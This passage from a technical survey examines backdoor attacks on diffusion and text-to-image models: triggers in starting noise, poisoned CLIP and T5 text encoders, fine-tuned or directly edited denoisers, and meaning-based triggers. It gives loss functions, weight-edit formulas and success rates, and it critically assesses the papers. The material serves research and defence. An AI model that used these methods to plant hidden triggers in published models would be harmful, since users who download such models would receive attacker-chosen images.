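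The contrast was the same with three other ODE samplers (UniPC, DPM-Solver and PNDM). BadDiffusion's error stayed at 0.235 or 0.236, while VillanDiffusion's was 0.0001 or less. Poisoning half the data instead of a fifth did not make BadDiffusion work better.

The paper's larger comparison on CIFAR-10 lists ten ODE configurations but probably tests fewer. In most of the tables, UniPC, DEIS and all four versions of DPM-Solver have identical scores to the last digit, and so do PNDM, Heun and LMSD. Different solvers should give slightly different pictures, as they do in the paper's results for latent diffusion. The software may have run the same solver under several names.

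### Faces, latent diffusion and score-based models

Chou and colleagues also attacked the larger face model and a latent diffusion model that draws faces without a text prompt. These are the results with the UniPC sampler:

| Model | Trigger and target | Poison rate | FID, clean model → backdoored | Error, clean model → backdoored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | Stop sign, hat | 10% | 11.15 → 8.95 | 0.241 → 0.012 |
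| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | Stop sign, hat | 20% | 11.15 → 8.97 | 0.241 → 0.0001 |
| DDPM, faces | Eyeglasses, cat | 20% | 13.93 → 20.67 | 0.385 → 0.003 |
| Latent diffusion, faces | Eyeglasses, cat | 70% | 23.35 → 24.03 | 0.384 → 0.372 |
| Latent diffusion, faces | Eyeglasses, cat | 90% | 23.35 → 23.01 | 0.384 → 0.0003 |
| Latent diffusion, faces | Stop sign, hat | 50% | 23.35 → 23.19 | 0.251 → 0.251 |
| Latent diffusion, faces | Stop sign, hat | 70% | 23.35 → 24.20 | 0.251 → 0.001 |

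The backdoor worked on the DDPM face model, but a user who compared FID scores might well have noticed it. The outcome also depended on the solver in ways the theory does not predict. In single runs with the stop sign and the hat at 20%, UniPC did not produce the target at all (error 0.244), while one version of DPM-Solver did (0.001).

The backdoor did not work on latent diffusion until most of the training data was poisoned. An attacker who controls training can use a poison rate of 90%, which barely reduced the quality of the clean pictures. Someone who can only add doctored pictures to another person's dataset cannot reach that rate. Chou and colleagues do not explain why the threshold is so high.

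The attack was weakest on score-based models. Even with extra training examples that showed the trigger alone, the error never fell below 0.10, and the best success rate Chou and colleagues report is 70%. The noise schedule is a likely reason. The noise in these models has to grow until it hides a full-strength picture, so it also hides a trigger of ordinary brightness, and the network can barely detect the trigger when generation starts.

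### Patterns that people cannot see

A stop sign pasted on thousands of training photographs is easy to spot, as is one in the starting noise if someone inspects it. Two papers from 2024 replace it with a faint pattern spread over the whole image. As with the grey box, small shifts add up. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 input by 0.2 puts the centres of clean and triggered noise 11 standard deviations apart.

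In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and Cheng (2024) alternate between optimising the trigger and training the model. They first hold the denoiser fixed, generate images from noise with the trigger, and adjust the trigger to bring the images closer to the target, capping the change to any single value to keep the pattern faint. They then hold the trigger fixed and train the denoiser on clean and poisoned examples. Adjusting the trigger requires keeping every intermediate sampler state in memory, so they shorten generation to 10 steps for CIFAR-10 and 3 for faces.

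Their training target contains a trigger correction derived directly for DDIM. It is almost the same as VillanDiffusion's, giving 0.865 in the one-pixel example where VillanDiffusion gives 0.870.

With a cap of 0.2 and 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the error relative to the target hat image was 0.003, and the FID was 11.76, compared with 12.80 for a clean model. On faces, with 30% poisoned, the error relative to the target cat image was 0.005. A cap of 0.1 still gave an error of 0.002 on CIFAR-10, and looser caps did not steadily reduce it. Small differences between these errors mean little, because the error for the hat at a cap of 0.2 was 0.003 in one of the paper's experiments and 0.00008 in another.

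Li and colleagues also describe a version that draws a new random trigger for every image, which they consider even stealthier. Its error was only 0.00002. But as they define it, the trigger has the same variance as the ordinary noise it is added to, so the starting noise has twice the usual variance. Anyone who computed that variance would notice at once.

In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024) design the trigger without using the diffusion model. They draw on attacks on image classifiers in which a single faint pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can make a classifier mislabel most pictures. They train a small network to produce such a pattern together with a slight warping of the image, and reward it when the classifier's label changes. Then they discard the warping, add the pattern to the training photographs and train the denoiser with VillanDiffusion's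 loss.

Han and colleagues report an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 5%, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion's visible trigger. In a separate comparison, a universal perturbation made by the standard method reached only 44%. Han and colleagues also report 100% with eleven samplers, but they describe separate set-ups for SDE and ODE samplers, so this does not show that one model works with both. The attack worked less well on score-based models, with an ASR of 12% when half the data was poisoned and 82% when 98% was poisoned. At 98%, the FID had risen from 24 to 73.

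The evidence that this trigger is invisible comes from photographs, where the pattern changes no value by more than 0.04 and has a total size (the square root of the summed squares) of 1.80, against 6.21 for earlier triggers. If the pattern were equally faint in the starting noise, clean and triggered noise would be only 1.8 standard deviations apart, and even the best cutoff between them would misclassify 18% of cases. Doubling the distance to allow for a different pixel scale would still leave an error rate of about 4%. Either error rate is hard to reconcile with a 100% success rate and undamaged clean pictures.

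The trigger in the noise is therefore probably much stronger than the one in the photographs. The paper's appendix also mentions that a DDPM model with no backdoor produces black pictures from the triggered noise, which a pattern as faint as the one in the photographs would be unlikely to cause. The result supports the claim that the trigger is hard to see in training data, but not that it is hard to detect in the noise.

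Both papers report that their triggers defeat Elijah, a defence that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model.

### Who can put the trigger there?

On a hosted service, the user types a prompt and the server draws the noise. Some services let the user choose a seed, the number that determines which random noise the server draws, but this doesn't let the user add a pattern to the noise. An outsider therefore can't use a noise trigger on a hosted service, whether the trigger is visible or not.

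Some open-source software lets the caller supply the starting latent. An attacker could use this on their own computer, but would gain little from making a model draw a picture they already have. To harm someone else, they would need to control the noise in the victim's software, and anyone with that access can usually replace the finished picture directly. Noise triggers make more sense as a watermark, since a model's owner can use one to check whether somebody has copied the model.

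Image inputs are a more realistic way to deliver the trigger. In inpainting, the user supplies a photograph with a missing part and the model fills it in. The photograph may come from a stranger, and the user has no reason to suspect it. Chou and colleagues repeated BadDiffusion's test on damaged pictures, this time with ODE samplers. At a poison rate of 20%, the error between the output and the target hat image was at most 0.003 for pictures damaged by noise or lines and about 0.02 for those missing a box-shaped area.

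Li and colleagues hid the trigger in the photograph given to a text-guided inpainting model. A small network computes a different pattern for each photograph and leaves the missing part untouched, because any change there would stand out. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 0.04, or about 5 of 255 brightness levels if the scale runs from −1 to 1. After fine-tuning on about 10,000 images, which took half an hour on one graphics card, the error between the triggered output and the target hat image was 0.007. Without the trigger, the model's FID was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the clean model.

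When the trigger is present, the model draws the hat whatever the prompt asks for. Text-guided software usually runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. Li and colleagues train the model to make the same prediction with or without the prompt when it sees the trigger, so there is no difference to amplify.

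This attack also avoids the sampler problem. The denoiser receives the photograph as a separate input at every step, so the trigger never enters the noise and the training target needs no correction for it. The attack's weakness is that resizing or compressing the photograph before it reaches the model could erase such small changes.

For general image-to-image generation, by contrast, the software typically adds noise to the user's picture and starts from that mixture. A trigger in the picture therefore enters the starting state, but at a reduced strength that depends on the user's settings. The inpainting results do not establish whether the weakened trigger would still work.

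### Does this carry over to current text-to-image models?

There is little evidence on this question. Chou and colleagues give a loss function for a noise trigger in a text-to-image model, but their experiments on Stable Diffusion use trigger words in the caption instead. Han and colleagues say they have results for latent diffusion, but their appendix's table of contents lists none. The only remaining evidence comes from the face model that needed a poison rate of 70% to 90%.

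These three papers include no experiments on rectified-flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux. In theory, such models should be easier to attack. A rectified-flow model mixes picture and noise along a straight line, (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, and the network predicts the direction of that line, ε − x_0. If the attacker adds r to the noise and uses y as the target, the direction becomes ε + r − y, and the ordinary sampler follows it without any correction. This is consistent with TrojFlow, where one sampler worked for both clean and triggered noise, but the model in that paper was small and didn't use text prompts.

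## How does tampering with the text encoder change the picture?

Prompts are easier for an attacker to reach than the starting noise, because people copy them from websites and use tools that rewrite them. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) puts the trigger in the prompt and the backdoor in the text encoder. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) credits it as the first work to backdoor a text-to-image diffusion model this way. The trigger can be a single Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". When a prompt contains it, the altered encoder outputs nearly the same vectors (the embedding) as the original encoder would for a prompt of the attacker's choice. In the paper's main example, a prompt about a boat on a lake produces pictures of Rick Astley, the singer whose music video is used in the internet prank that the title refers to.

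The attacker needs only the original encoder, which is public, and a collection of English captions. Training uses no images and never runs the denoiser. The attacker then publishes the altered encoder, for example at a web address that resembles the real one. People download text encoders separately. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 114,700 downloads for the most popular one on the model-sharing site Civitai.

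### Two losses

Struppek and colleagues start with two copies of the encoder. One, E, stays fixed and supplies the correct outputs. Training changes the other, E′. The first loss plants the backdoor:

L_backdoor = −average over captions v of cos(E(y_t), E′(v ⊕ t))

Here v ⊕ t is a caption with the trigger t in it, and y_t is the text whose embedding the attacker wants it to have. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and the minus sign means that training pushes it up. The second loss keeps the encoder normal on captions w without the trigger:

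L_utility = −average over captions w of cos(E(w), E′(w))

Training minimises L_utility + β · L_backdoor, with β = 0.1 in most of the experiments. Without the utility loss, the encoder could minimise the backdoor loss by giving every prompt the target's embedding.

The choice of y_t determines what the trigger does. To replace the whole picture, the attacker uses the same y_t for every caption, such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". To add an attribute, the attacker takes the original caption and replaces the word containing the trigger with the attribute. For example, if the caption is "a dog on a sofa, photo" and the trigger is in "photo", y_t could be "a dog on a sofa, black and white photo". The attacker puts the trigger in a different word each time during training, so the encoder learns to keep the rest of the caption.

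By this definition, the word containing the trigger loses its own meaning. A trigger in "dog" would remove the dog from the image, which is presumably why Struppek and colleagues often put the trigger in an extra keyword in the prompt.

An ordinary word can also be the trigger. Struppek and colleagues linked the word "male" to extra attributes and swapped politicians' names for other people's. They also used the method as a safety measure by mapping words associated with nudity to an empty string. This suppressed explicit pictures for those words, but a prompt about taking a shower could still produce nudity.

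### One prompt from letter to picture

Suppose someone enters "A boat on a lake, oil painting" with the Cyrillic letter in "boat". That letter has its own character code, so the software splits the word into different tokens. The original encoder would still produce vectors that describe a lake scene, as if "boat" were misspelt. The altered encoder instead produces vectors close to those for "A photo of Rick Astley dancing".

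The attacker has not changed the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V, so the keys and values are close to those for a prompt that openly asks for Rick Astley, and the denoiser draws Astley. The denoiser's usual extra run without a prompt should barely change, because it involves no trigger. With the same starting noise, the image should look much like the one the original model draws for the target sentence. Comparing the denoiser's weights with the official release would show no difference.

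The trigger's position in the prompt affects how much of the encoding it can change. CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it. A trigger in "boat" can change every vector from that point on, including those for the padding that fills the prompt up to 77 tokens, but a trigger in "oil" comes too late to change the vectors for "boat" and "lake". This probably explains why parts of the original scene sometimes remain in the picture, particularly when the trigger is in an added keyword. Struppek and colleagues report this failure and note that the attacker may have to replace more than one letter to remove those parts.

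### Only pictures the model could already draw

The denoiser draws a picture x from a distribution p(x | c) that depends on the embedding c. The original model draws from p(x | E(y_t)) when someone types the target prompt, and the backdoored model draws from p(x | E′(v ⊕ t)) when the trigger is present. Training makes E′(v ⊕ t) nearly equal to E(y_t) and does not change the denoiser, so the two distributions are nearly the same.

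The triggered pictures therefore vary as much as any others for that prompt. The attacker cannot force the model to produce one exact picture, whereas BadDiffusion can with its cat, and cannot add a face or logo that the model never learned. Struppek and colleagues point out that the backdoor fails if the generator cannot generate the target, for instance because its developers filtered the training data. An encoder could in principle output vectors that no prompt produces, but the denoiser would still have to be able to generate the resulting picture.

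Their measurements fit this account. They used a clean CLIP model to score how well each picture matched the target prompt, with 100 being a perfect match. Pictures generated from triggered prompts scored 30.8 on average, and pictures the original model generated directly from the target prompts scored 30.3. Pictures made with an encoder trained the same way but without the backdoor loss scored 15.7. The first two scores are not exactly comparable, because the first covers five target prompts and the second covers 35.

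Even with this limit, the attacker can still produce most kinds of objectionable images, because image models can already draw them. A filter that checks only the prompt would miss these images, since the prompt mentions only a boat. The attack can also serve a commercial purpose. Li and colleagues suggest a backdoor that makes every request for a cola produce an image of a Pepsi.

### How well it worked

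For each setting, Struppek and colleagues trained five encoders, each with one whole-picture backdoor and a different target. In the table, ImageNet accuracy is the share of photographs that the encoder labels correctly when paired with CLIP's image encoder.

| Encoder | Triggered prompts: similarity to target | Other prompts: similarity to original encoder | FID | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
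| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| Utility loss only (β = 0) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.1% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 17.55 | 69.3% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.85 | 69.0% |
| β = 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 | 8.8% |
| Backdoor loss only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

The control encoder, trained without the backdoor loss, produced clean pictures no better than those of the backdoored encoder, so the small rise in FID at β = 0.1 comes from the fine-tuning and not from the backdoor. But these averages can hide local damage. Chen and Zhu (2026) found in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* that prompts close in meaning to the target can change much more than others.

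The embedding does not need to match the target exactly. At β = 0.01 the similarity was only 0.77, but the pictures scored 29.6 for matching the target prompt, almost as high as at β = 0.1.

Struppek and colleagues also report a "z-score" of 102, which is easy to misread. It takes the difference between the similarity among triggered prompts and the similarity among normal prompts, then divides it by the variance instead of the standard deviation. Since cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, the difference can be at most about 14 standard deviations. The score also doesn't measure whether the triggered prompts matched the right target. It was highest, at 525, for the ruined encoder in the last row of the table.

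Planting one backdoor took only about 100 seconds on a single graphics card, and using more than 3,200 triggered captions did not improve the attack further. Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alike letters worked as well as the Cyrillic one, and emojis worked too. A filter could look for foreign letters, but it would miss triggers that are ordinary words.

Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character, and the triggers still produced their targets. The z-score fell as they added more whole-picture backdoors, while attribute backdoors showed little change. They also put an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search engine without adapting it. With each trigger, the same query about a boat returned pictures close to that trigger's target, so the backdoors can also work in other systems that use the encoder.

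Attributes were less reliable when they clashed with something distinctive. For example, the backdoor sometimes failed to change the appearance of a celebrity.

### Editing a single layer

TWIST, the 2025 attack by Li and colleagues, gets a similar result without any training captions. It changes one layer in the middle of the encoder by adding the product of two vectors, u and v, to the layer's weight matrix W. For an input h, the layer's output becomes

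(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v · h)u

The attacker chooses v so that v · h is large for the trigger word and close to zero for other words. Only the trigger then adds a noticeable amount of u to the output. An optimisation finds the u that moves the final embedding to the target. This takes 25 seconds. Across five targets on Stable Diffusion 1.5, TWIST succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as Rickrolling in the same test.

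On other models, TWIST did better than Rickrolling. With "dog" as the trigger and a cat as the target, TWIST succeeded 98% of the time on both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, while Rickrolling succeeded 0% of the time on 2.1 and 79% on XL. The paper doesn't explain why Rickrolling failed completely on 2.1. Rickrolling's results may depend on the settings, since *Tuning Just Enough* reports 98% for an object swap with the same method on XL.

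Li and colleagues also tested whether encoder backdoors survive when users customise their models with LoRA adapters, small add-on files that teach a model a style or subject. Across five adapters unrelated to the target, Rickrolling's success rate averaged 81% and TWIST's 88%. Across five adapters for drawing dogs, the averages fell to 50% and 64%, and one of these adapters disabled both backdoors completely.

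### Models with several encoders

If a model has only one text encoder, an attacker who alters it controls all the information about the prompt that reaches the denoiser. Stable Diffusion 3 has three encoders: two CLIP models, CLIP-L and the larger CLIP-G, and T5-XXL, which has 4.7 billion parameters. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced the model, it joins the vectors from the two CLIP encoders side by side to make 77 rows, and T5 supplies another 77. The CLIP encoders also provide a summary of the whole prompt, which goes to the denoiser separately. If an attacker alters only the CLIP encoders, the T5 rows, half of the total, still describe what the user asked for.

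*Tuning Just Enough* tested which encoders an attacker has to change. It trained each encoder separately with Rickrolling's two losses, then tried all seven combinations of altered and original encoders. The trigger was again a Cyrillic "o".

The paper also tested altering the encoders with LoRA, the same technique used for the users' add-ons, which requires training far fewer values. For each chosen weight matrix, the attacker trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original weights, which stay fixed during training. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a pair of matrices measuring 4,096 × 4 and 4 × 4,096 has 32,768 in total.

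| Target | Smallest set of encoders that matched altering all three | Success, all weights of all three encoders trained | Success, adapters on the smallest set | Adapter parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5 | 97.8% | 99% | 11.40 million |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.32 million |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 8.06 million |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.06 million |

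The adapters add between 0.11% and 0.2% of the three encoders' 5,584 million parameters, but closer to 1% of the parameters in the CLIP encoders that the attacker changes. The quality of clean images barely dropped, with an FID of 25.01 at worst against 24.46 for the original model. The adapters also matched or nearly matched full training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL.

Altering both CLIP encoders replaced the whole picture only 70% of the time, probably because the original T5 still supplies a full description of the user's scene. The paper also reports strong results from altering fewer than all three encoders when T5 was included, so an attacker may not always need to alter all three.

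It is more surprising that altering CLIP-G alone could swap a dog for a cat, a cup or a banana, since two unaltered encoders also processed the prompt. The position of the trigger may explain this. In the object test, the Cyrillic letter was always inside the word "dog", so the other two encoders received a misspelt word and may have given the denoiser only weak evidence of a dog. If so, an attacker who put the trigger elsewhere in the prompt might need to alter more encoders. The paper did not test this.

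Style may be easy to change through CLIP because Stable Diffusion 3's denoiser often had to work without T5 during training. Its developers blanked out each encoder's output about 46% of the time. When they removed T5 from the finished model, people rated the pictures just as attractive. Removing it mattered mainly for prompts that were very detailed or asked for text in the picture.

Actions were the hardest target. The backdoor had to change "pointing" to "holding", "touching" or "kissing", and even altering all three encoders worked only 76% of the time. The unmodified denoiser is probably part of the reason, since the backdoor can't make it better at drawing people kissing animals. The triggered pictures scored 22.98 for matching the target prompt, close to the clean model's baseline of 23.18.

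Small differences between these success rates mean little because the whole-picture and style tests used only 50 captions. In the whole-picture tests, a model checked only whether the target was present, not whether the user's original scene had disappeared, so a picture that mixed the two could count as a success.

Flux also has more than one encoder, but it takes all its token vectors from T5 and uses CLIP only for the summary, according to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025). That makes T5 the obvious encoder to attack. When Li and colleagues edited T5 with TWIST and left CLIP unchanged, the word "dog" produced a cat 95% of the time. The quality of clean pictures fell more than on the Stable Diffusion models, with FID rising from 29.48 to 32.75.

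## How can the image generator itself be altered to respond to a trigger phrase?

Altering the denoiser can let an attacker produce images that the original denoiser could not generate, which altering only the text encoder cannot do. The attacker can either train the denoiser further on captions that contain the trigger or calculate new values for a few of its weight matrices without training. Both methods can leave the text encoder as its developers published it, so checking that file would not reveal the backdoor.

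### Training on captions with a trigger

VillanDiffusion, the 2023 framework that made noise triggers work with more samplers, also includes a simple attack of this kind. Chou and colleagues took Stable Diffusion 1.4, froze its text encoder and trained the denoiser through small LoRA adapters. Each training example adds two terms to the loss:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, t, c′)‖²

Here x_t is an ordinary training picture with noise added, and c is the embedding of its caption. In the second term, y_t is the attacker's target picture with noise added, and c′ is the embedding of the same caption with the trigger word attached. Both terms are the usual training loss for a text-to-image model. The denoiser learns the trigger like any other word, except that it is always paired with the same picture. Generation starts from ordinary noise, so the loss needs no correction for a trigger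 in the noise, and the attack should not depend on the sampler.

Chou and colleagues tried ten triggers on two datasets, one of faces with descriptions and one of 833 captioned Pokémon pictures. For each trigger, they measured how similar a caption's embeddings were with and without it. The nonsense word "mignneko" changed the embedding a lot in both datasets, and the backdoor worked well. When a trigger barely changed the embedding, the model became about equally likely to produce the target with and without the trigger. The word "anonymous" changed the embeddings of the face descriptions considerably and worked there, but it hardly changed those of the Pokémon captions and worked badly.

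This happens because the encoder is frozen. The denoiser receives only the embeddings, so it cannot treat two captions differently if their embeddings are nearly the same. If the embeddings were identical, a perfectly trained denoiser would learn to associate them with the target half the time, and it would generate the target for about half of all prompts. Attackers who retrain the encoder avoid this problem because they can push any two embeddings apart. Otherwise, they need a trigger that the encoder already distinguishes from normal text.

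### A frozen copy as the teacher

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BadT2I, a subtler attack designed to change part of the requested picture and leave the rest, rather than produce a single target picture. It also fine-tunes the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the encoder frozen. A second, clean copy of the denoiser stays fixed and supplies much of the training signal.

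Suppose the trigger should turn dogs into cats. The attacker takes a photograph of a cat with the caption "a cat sits in an umbrella" and adds noise to it. The frozen copy receives the noisy photograph with its true caption and predicts the noise. The denoiser in training receives the same noisy photograph, but with the trigger and the words "a dog sits in an umbrella". Training penalises the difference between the two predictions:

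L_object = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_dog+trigger) − ε_clean(z_t, t, c_cat)‖²

The trained denoiser therefore treats "dog" with the trigger as the clean denoiser treats "cat". For a style backdoor, the frozen copy receives the caption with words such as "watercolor painting" added, while the denoiser being trained receives the caption with the trigger added instead. The pixel backdoor, which puts a small picture in the upper left corner, can't work this way because no caption would make the clean model draw that exact patch. Zhai and colleagues instead paste the patch into the training photographs and use the true noise as the training target.

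All three backdoors also need a second loss to preserve normal behaviour:

L_reg = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_clean(z_t, t, c)‖²

One loss makes the two denoisers agree on captions without the trigger. Zhai and colleagues weight the two losses equally. In their tests, the trigger was an invisible zero-width character.

| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Training steps | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
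| Pixel | A 128 × 128 picture in the corner | 2,000 | 88.5% to 98.8% |
| Object | A cat instead of a dog, or a bicycle instead of a motorbike | 8,000 | 65.8% and 73.0% |
| Style | A black-and-white photograph, a watercolour or an oil painting | 8,000 | 60.1% to 75.7% |

The FID stayed between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the clean model. The object backdoor needed only 250 captioned pictures of each object. Zhai and colleagues used the frozen copy as the teacher for this backdoor because they feared the model would overfit to so few pictures. The frozen copy's predictions are also a steadier signal than the true noise, which is random.

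With the object backdoor, the model drew a kitten when the prompt contained "puppy", a word that never appeared in the backdoor training. The denoiser had apparently learned a shift from dogs to cats that also applied to related words.

A trigger made of ordinary words looks harmless, but the attacker has to teach the model to ignore similar prompts. When Zhai and colleagues used "I love diffusion" as the trigger for the pixel backdoor, the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only some of these words. They fixed this by changing the captions in the second loss. They put fragments of the trigger at the front of half of the captions, and the whole trigger somewhere other than the beginning in the other half. After that, only the complete phrase at the start of a prompt activated the backdoor.

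### Teaching the model a false word

Personalisation methods teach a model to draw a specific subject, such as a user's own dog, by training it on a few photographs paired with a made-up name. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, turned these methods into an attack by pairing the name with photographs of a different object. After training on four to six pictures of one backpack labelled "[V] dog", the model draws that backpack when prompted for a "[V] dog".

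The two methods tested store the new name in different places. Textual Inversion adds an entry to the text encoder's dictionary and learns a vector for it. The denoiser stays frozen, so strictly speaking this version doesn't alter the image generator. DreamBooth spells the name with existing tokens, such as "[", "V" and "]", and trains the denoiser to draw the subject when they appear in the prompt.

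Textual Inversion produced a much more reliable backdoor than DreamBooth. Its success rate was at least 99% across five kinds of target object and two trigger phrases. With DreamBooth and the phrase "[V] car", success ranged from 44% for a bowl of berries to 99% for a can. Huang and colleagues explain that the denoiser already strongly associates the word "car" with cars, so it sometimes generates a car instead of the attacker's object.

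The damage to other prompts differed even more. Huang and colleagues asked the backdoored models for seven ordinary things without the trigger and had a CLIP model check the results. These are the averages over the models:

| Request | Clean model | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backpack | 98% | 99% | 9% |
| Can | 96% | 99% | 42% |
| Dog | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Car | 100% | 99% | 21% |
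| Fridge | 94% | 99% | 6% |

A user would notice at once that a model cannot draw a fridge. The model probably loses this ability because the denoiser's weights are used for every prompt, and a handful of pictures of one object contain no information about how to draw anything else. BadT2I's second loss guards against such damage. Textual Inversion avoids it because the learned vector has no effect unless the new entry appears in the prompt.

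That entry can consist of ordinary words. Huang and colleagues made "beautiful car" a single new entry that produced pictures of a Chow Chow, while "beautiful" and "car" kept their meanings in other prompts. They argue that a user could hardly find the added entry among tens of thousands of others. But the original dictionary is public, so comparing the two lists would reveal it. The added entry would attract less suspicion if the publisher openly offered a personalised model, because users expect such models to have additional entries.

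Huang and colleagues say the attack is possible with a single image, but they tested this only indirectly. They always used six pictures and replaced some of the target dog pictures with ordinary cars. With three dogs and three cars, Textual Inversion succeeded 75% of the time for "[V] car", but with one dog and five cars it succeeded 1% of the time. Because the car pictures work against the backdoor, these results don't show how well one dog picture would work on its own.

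### Rewriting the cross-attention matrices

EvilEdit needs neither pictures nor training. In the denoiser's cross-attention layers, the matrices W_K and W_V turn each text vector into the key and value that guide the picture. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, reasoned that if the trigger phrase had the same keys and values as the target phrase, the denoiser would draw the target. For each matrix W they therefore look for a new matrix W* that minimises

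‖W*c_tr − Wc_ta‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

where c_tr is the text encoder's vector for the trigger and c_ta its vector for the target. The first term pulls the trigger's projection towards the target's original one. The second penalises changes to the matrix, and λ sets how heavily. Because both terms are squares, an exact formula gives the best answer:

W* = (W c_ta c_trᵀ + λW)(c_tr c_trᵀ + λI)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix. With one trigger vector of length 1, the formula simplifies to

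W* = W + (Wc_ta − Wc_tr) c_trᵀ / (1 + λ)

The edit adds the product of two vectors to the old matrix, as TWIST does in the text encoder. Suppose λ is 0.1. Multiplying W* by the trigger gives

W*c_tr = (Wc_ta + 0.1 · Wc_tr) / 1.1 = 0.91 · Wc_ta + 0.09 · Wc_tr

so the trigger's new projection is 91% target and 9% original. Now take a vector v that is orthogonal to the trigger. Then c_trᵀv is zero, the added part disappears, and W*v equals Wv exactly.

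Most real words lie in between. If v also has length 1 and its cosine similarity to the trigger is 0.5, its projection moves by 0.5/1.1, or 45%, of the difference between the target's and the trigger's projections. A backdoor on "beautiful cat" can therefore also affect "cat", as Wang and colleagues observed. They whitelisted the trigger's separate words by adding another squared term for each word, to penalise any change in that word's projection. Prompts for a cat or a beautiful flower then gave normal pictures again.

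Wang and colleagues set λ to 1 in most experiments. This would mix the target and original evenly for a vector of length 1, but the vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 are much longer. The encoder's last layer scales their 768 numbers to a typical size of about 1, which suggests a length of around 28 and a target share of 28²/(28² + 1), or 99.9%. *REDEditing* (2025) describes EvilEdit's objective using W* for the clean matrix instead of the edited one.

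At λ = 0.001, the edited model could no longer generate normal images. The single-pair formula does not predict this, because with such long vectors it gives almost the same result for λ = 0.001 as for λ = 1. The whitelist is a more likely cause. "Beautiful cat" and "cat" have similar vectors, but the edit has to map them to different outputs. When the penalty is this weak, the edit can make a very large change along the direction in which the two vectors differ, which also affects many other words.

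The edit took one second on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and altered 2.2% of the denoiser's parameters. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target, all 1,000 test pictures contained a zebra. They all came from one prompt, "a photo of a beautiful cat", so the test varied only the starting noise, not the scene. The FID rose only from 16.16 to 16.29. With five backdoors in one model, the success rate was still 99.5%, though each added backdoor changed the model's normal pictures further.

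The target can also be an image. Wang and colleagues first use Textual Inversion, which takes about five minutes, to find a vector that makes the clean model draw something like the image. They then use this vector as c_ta. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (2026) also targets specific objects, but its AttnBackdoor method trains the same key and value matrices on example images. Its reported success rate is 97.2%.

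### Triggers defined by meaning

EvilEdit still depends on particular words, whereas SemBD, introduced in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), responds to a situation described in the prompt. One of its triggers is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly" activates the backdoor as well as a plainer sentence does, and a prompt with emojis in place of the animals also worked.

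The attacker writes 11 versions of the trigger sentence and trains only the key and value matrices for 800 steps. Training brings the keys and values for each version close to those the clean model computes for the target prompt. The method works because the text encoder maps sentences with similar meanings to similar vectors, and multiplying similar vectors by the same matrix gives similar results. Chen and colleagues tested 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5, and all activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

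The same similarity means that an incomplete description, such as a sentence about a cat in a garden that leaves out the butterfly, can also activate the backdoor. Without a safeguard, incomplete descriptions activated it 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on XL. Chen and colleagues therefore cut the trigger sentences into fragments and add a loss that keeps the keys and values for these fragments unchanged. With the loss at the strength they recommend, the rates fell to 3% and 6%. They built the test prompts from the training fragments, so these lower rates probably understate how often other incomplete descriptions would activate the backdoor.

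Results for complete sentences with one element missing were less favourable, especially on XL:

| Prompt | False activations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | False activations, XL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No object | 3.0% | 0% |
| No scene | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated | 0% | 0% |

VillanDiffusion's finding about similar captions may explain the difference. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the complete test sentences had an average similarity of 0.81 to the trigger, compared with 0.66 to 0.76 for those missing one element. On XL the figures were 0.94 and 0.89 to 0.93, a much smaller gap, which makes the two kinds of sentence harder to distinguish. Similarity doesn't fully explain the results, though, because among the incomplete sentences on XL, those without an action were the closest to the trigger but not the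 most likely to activate the backdoor.

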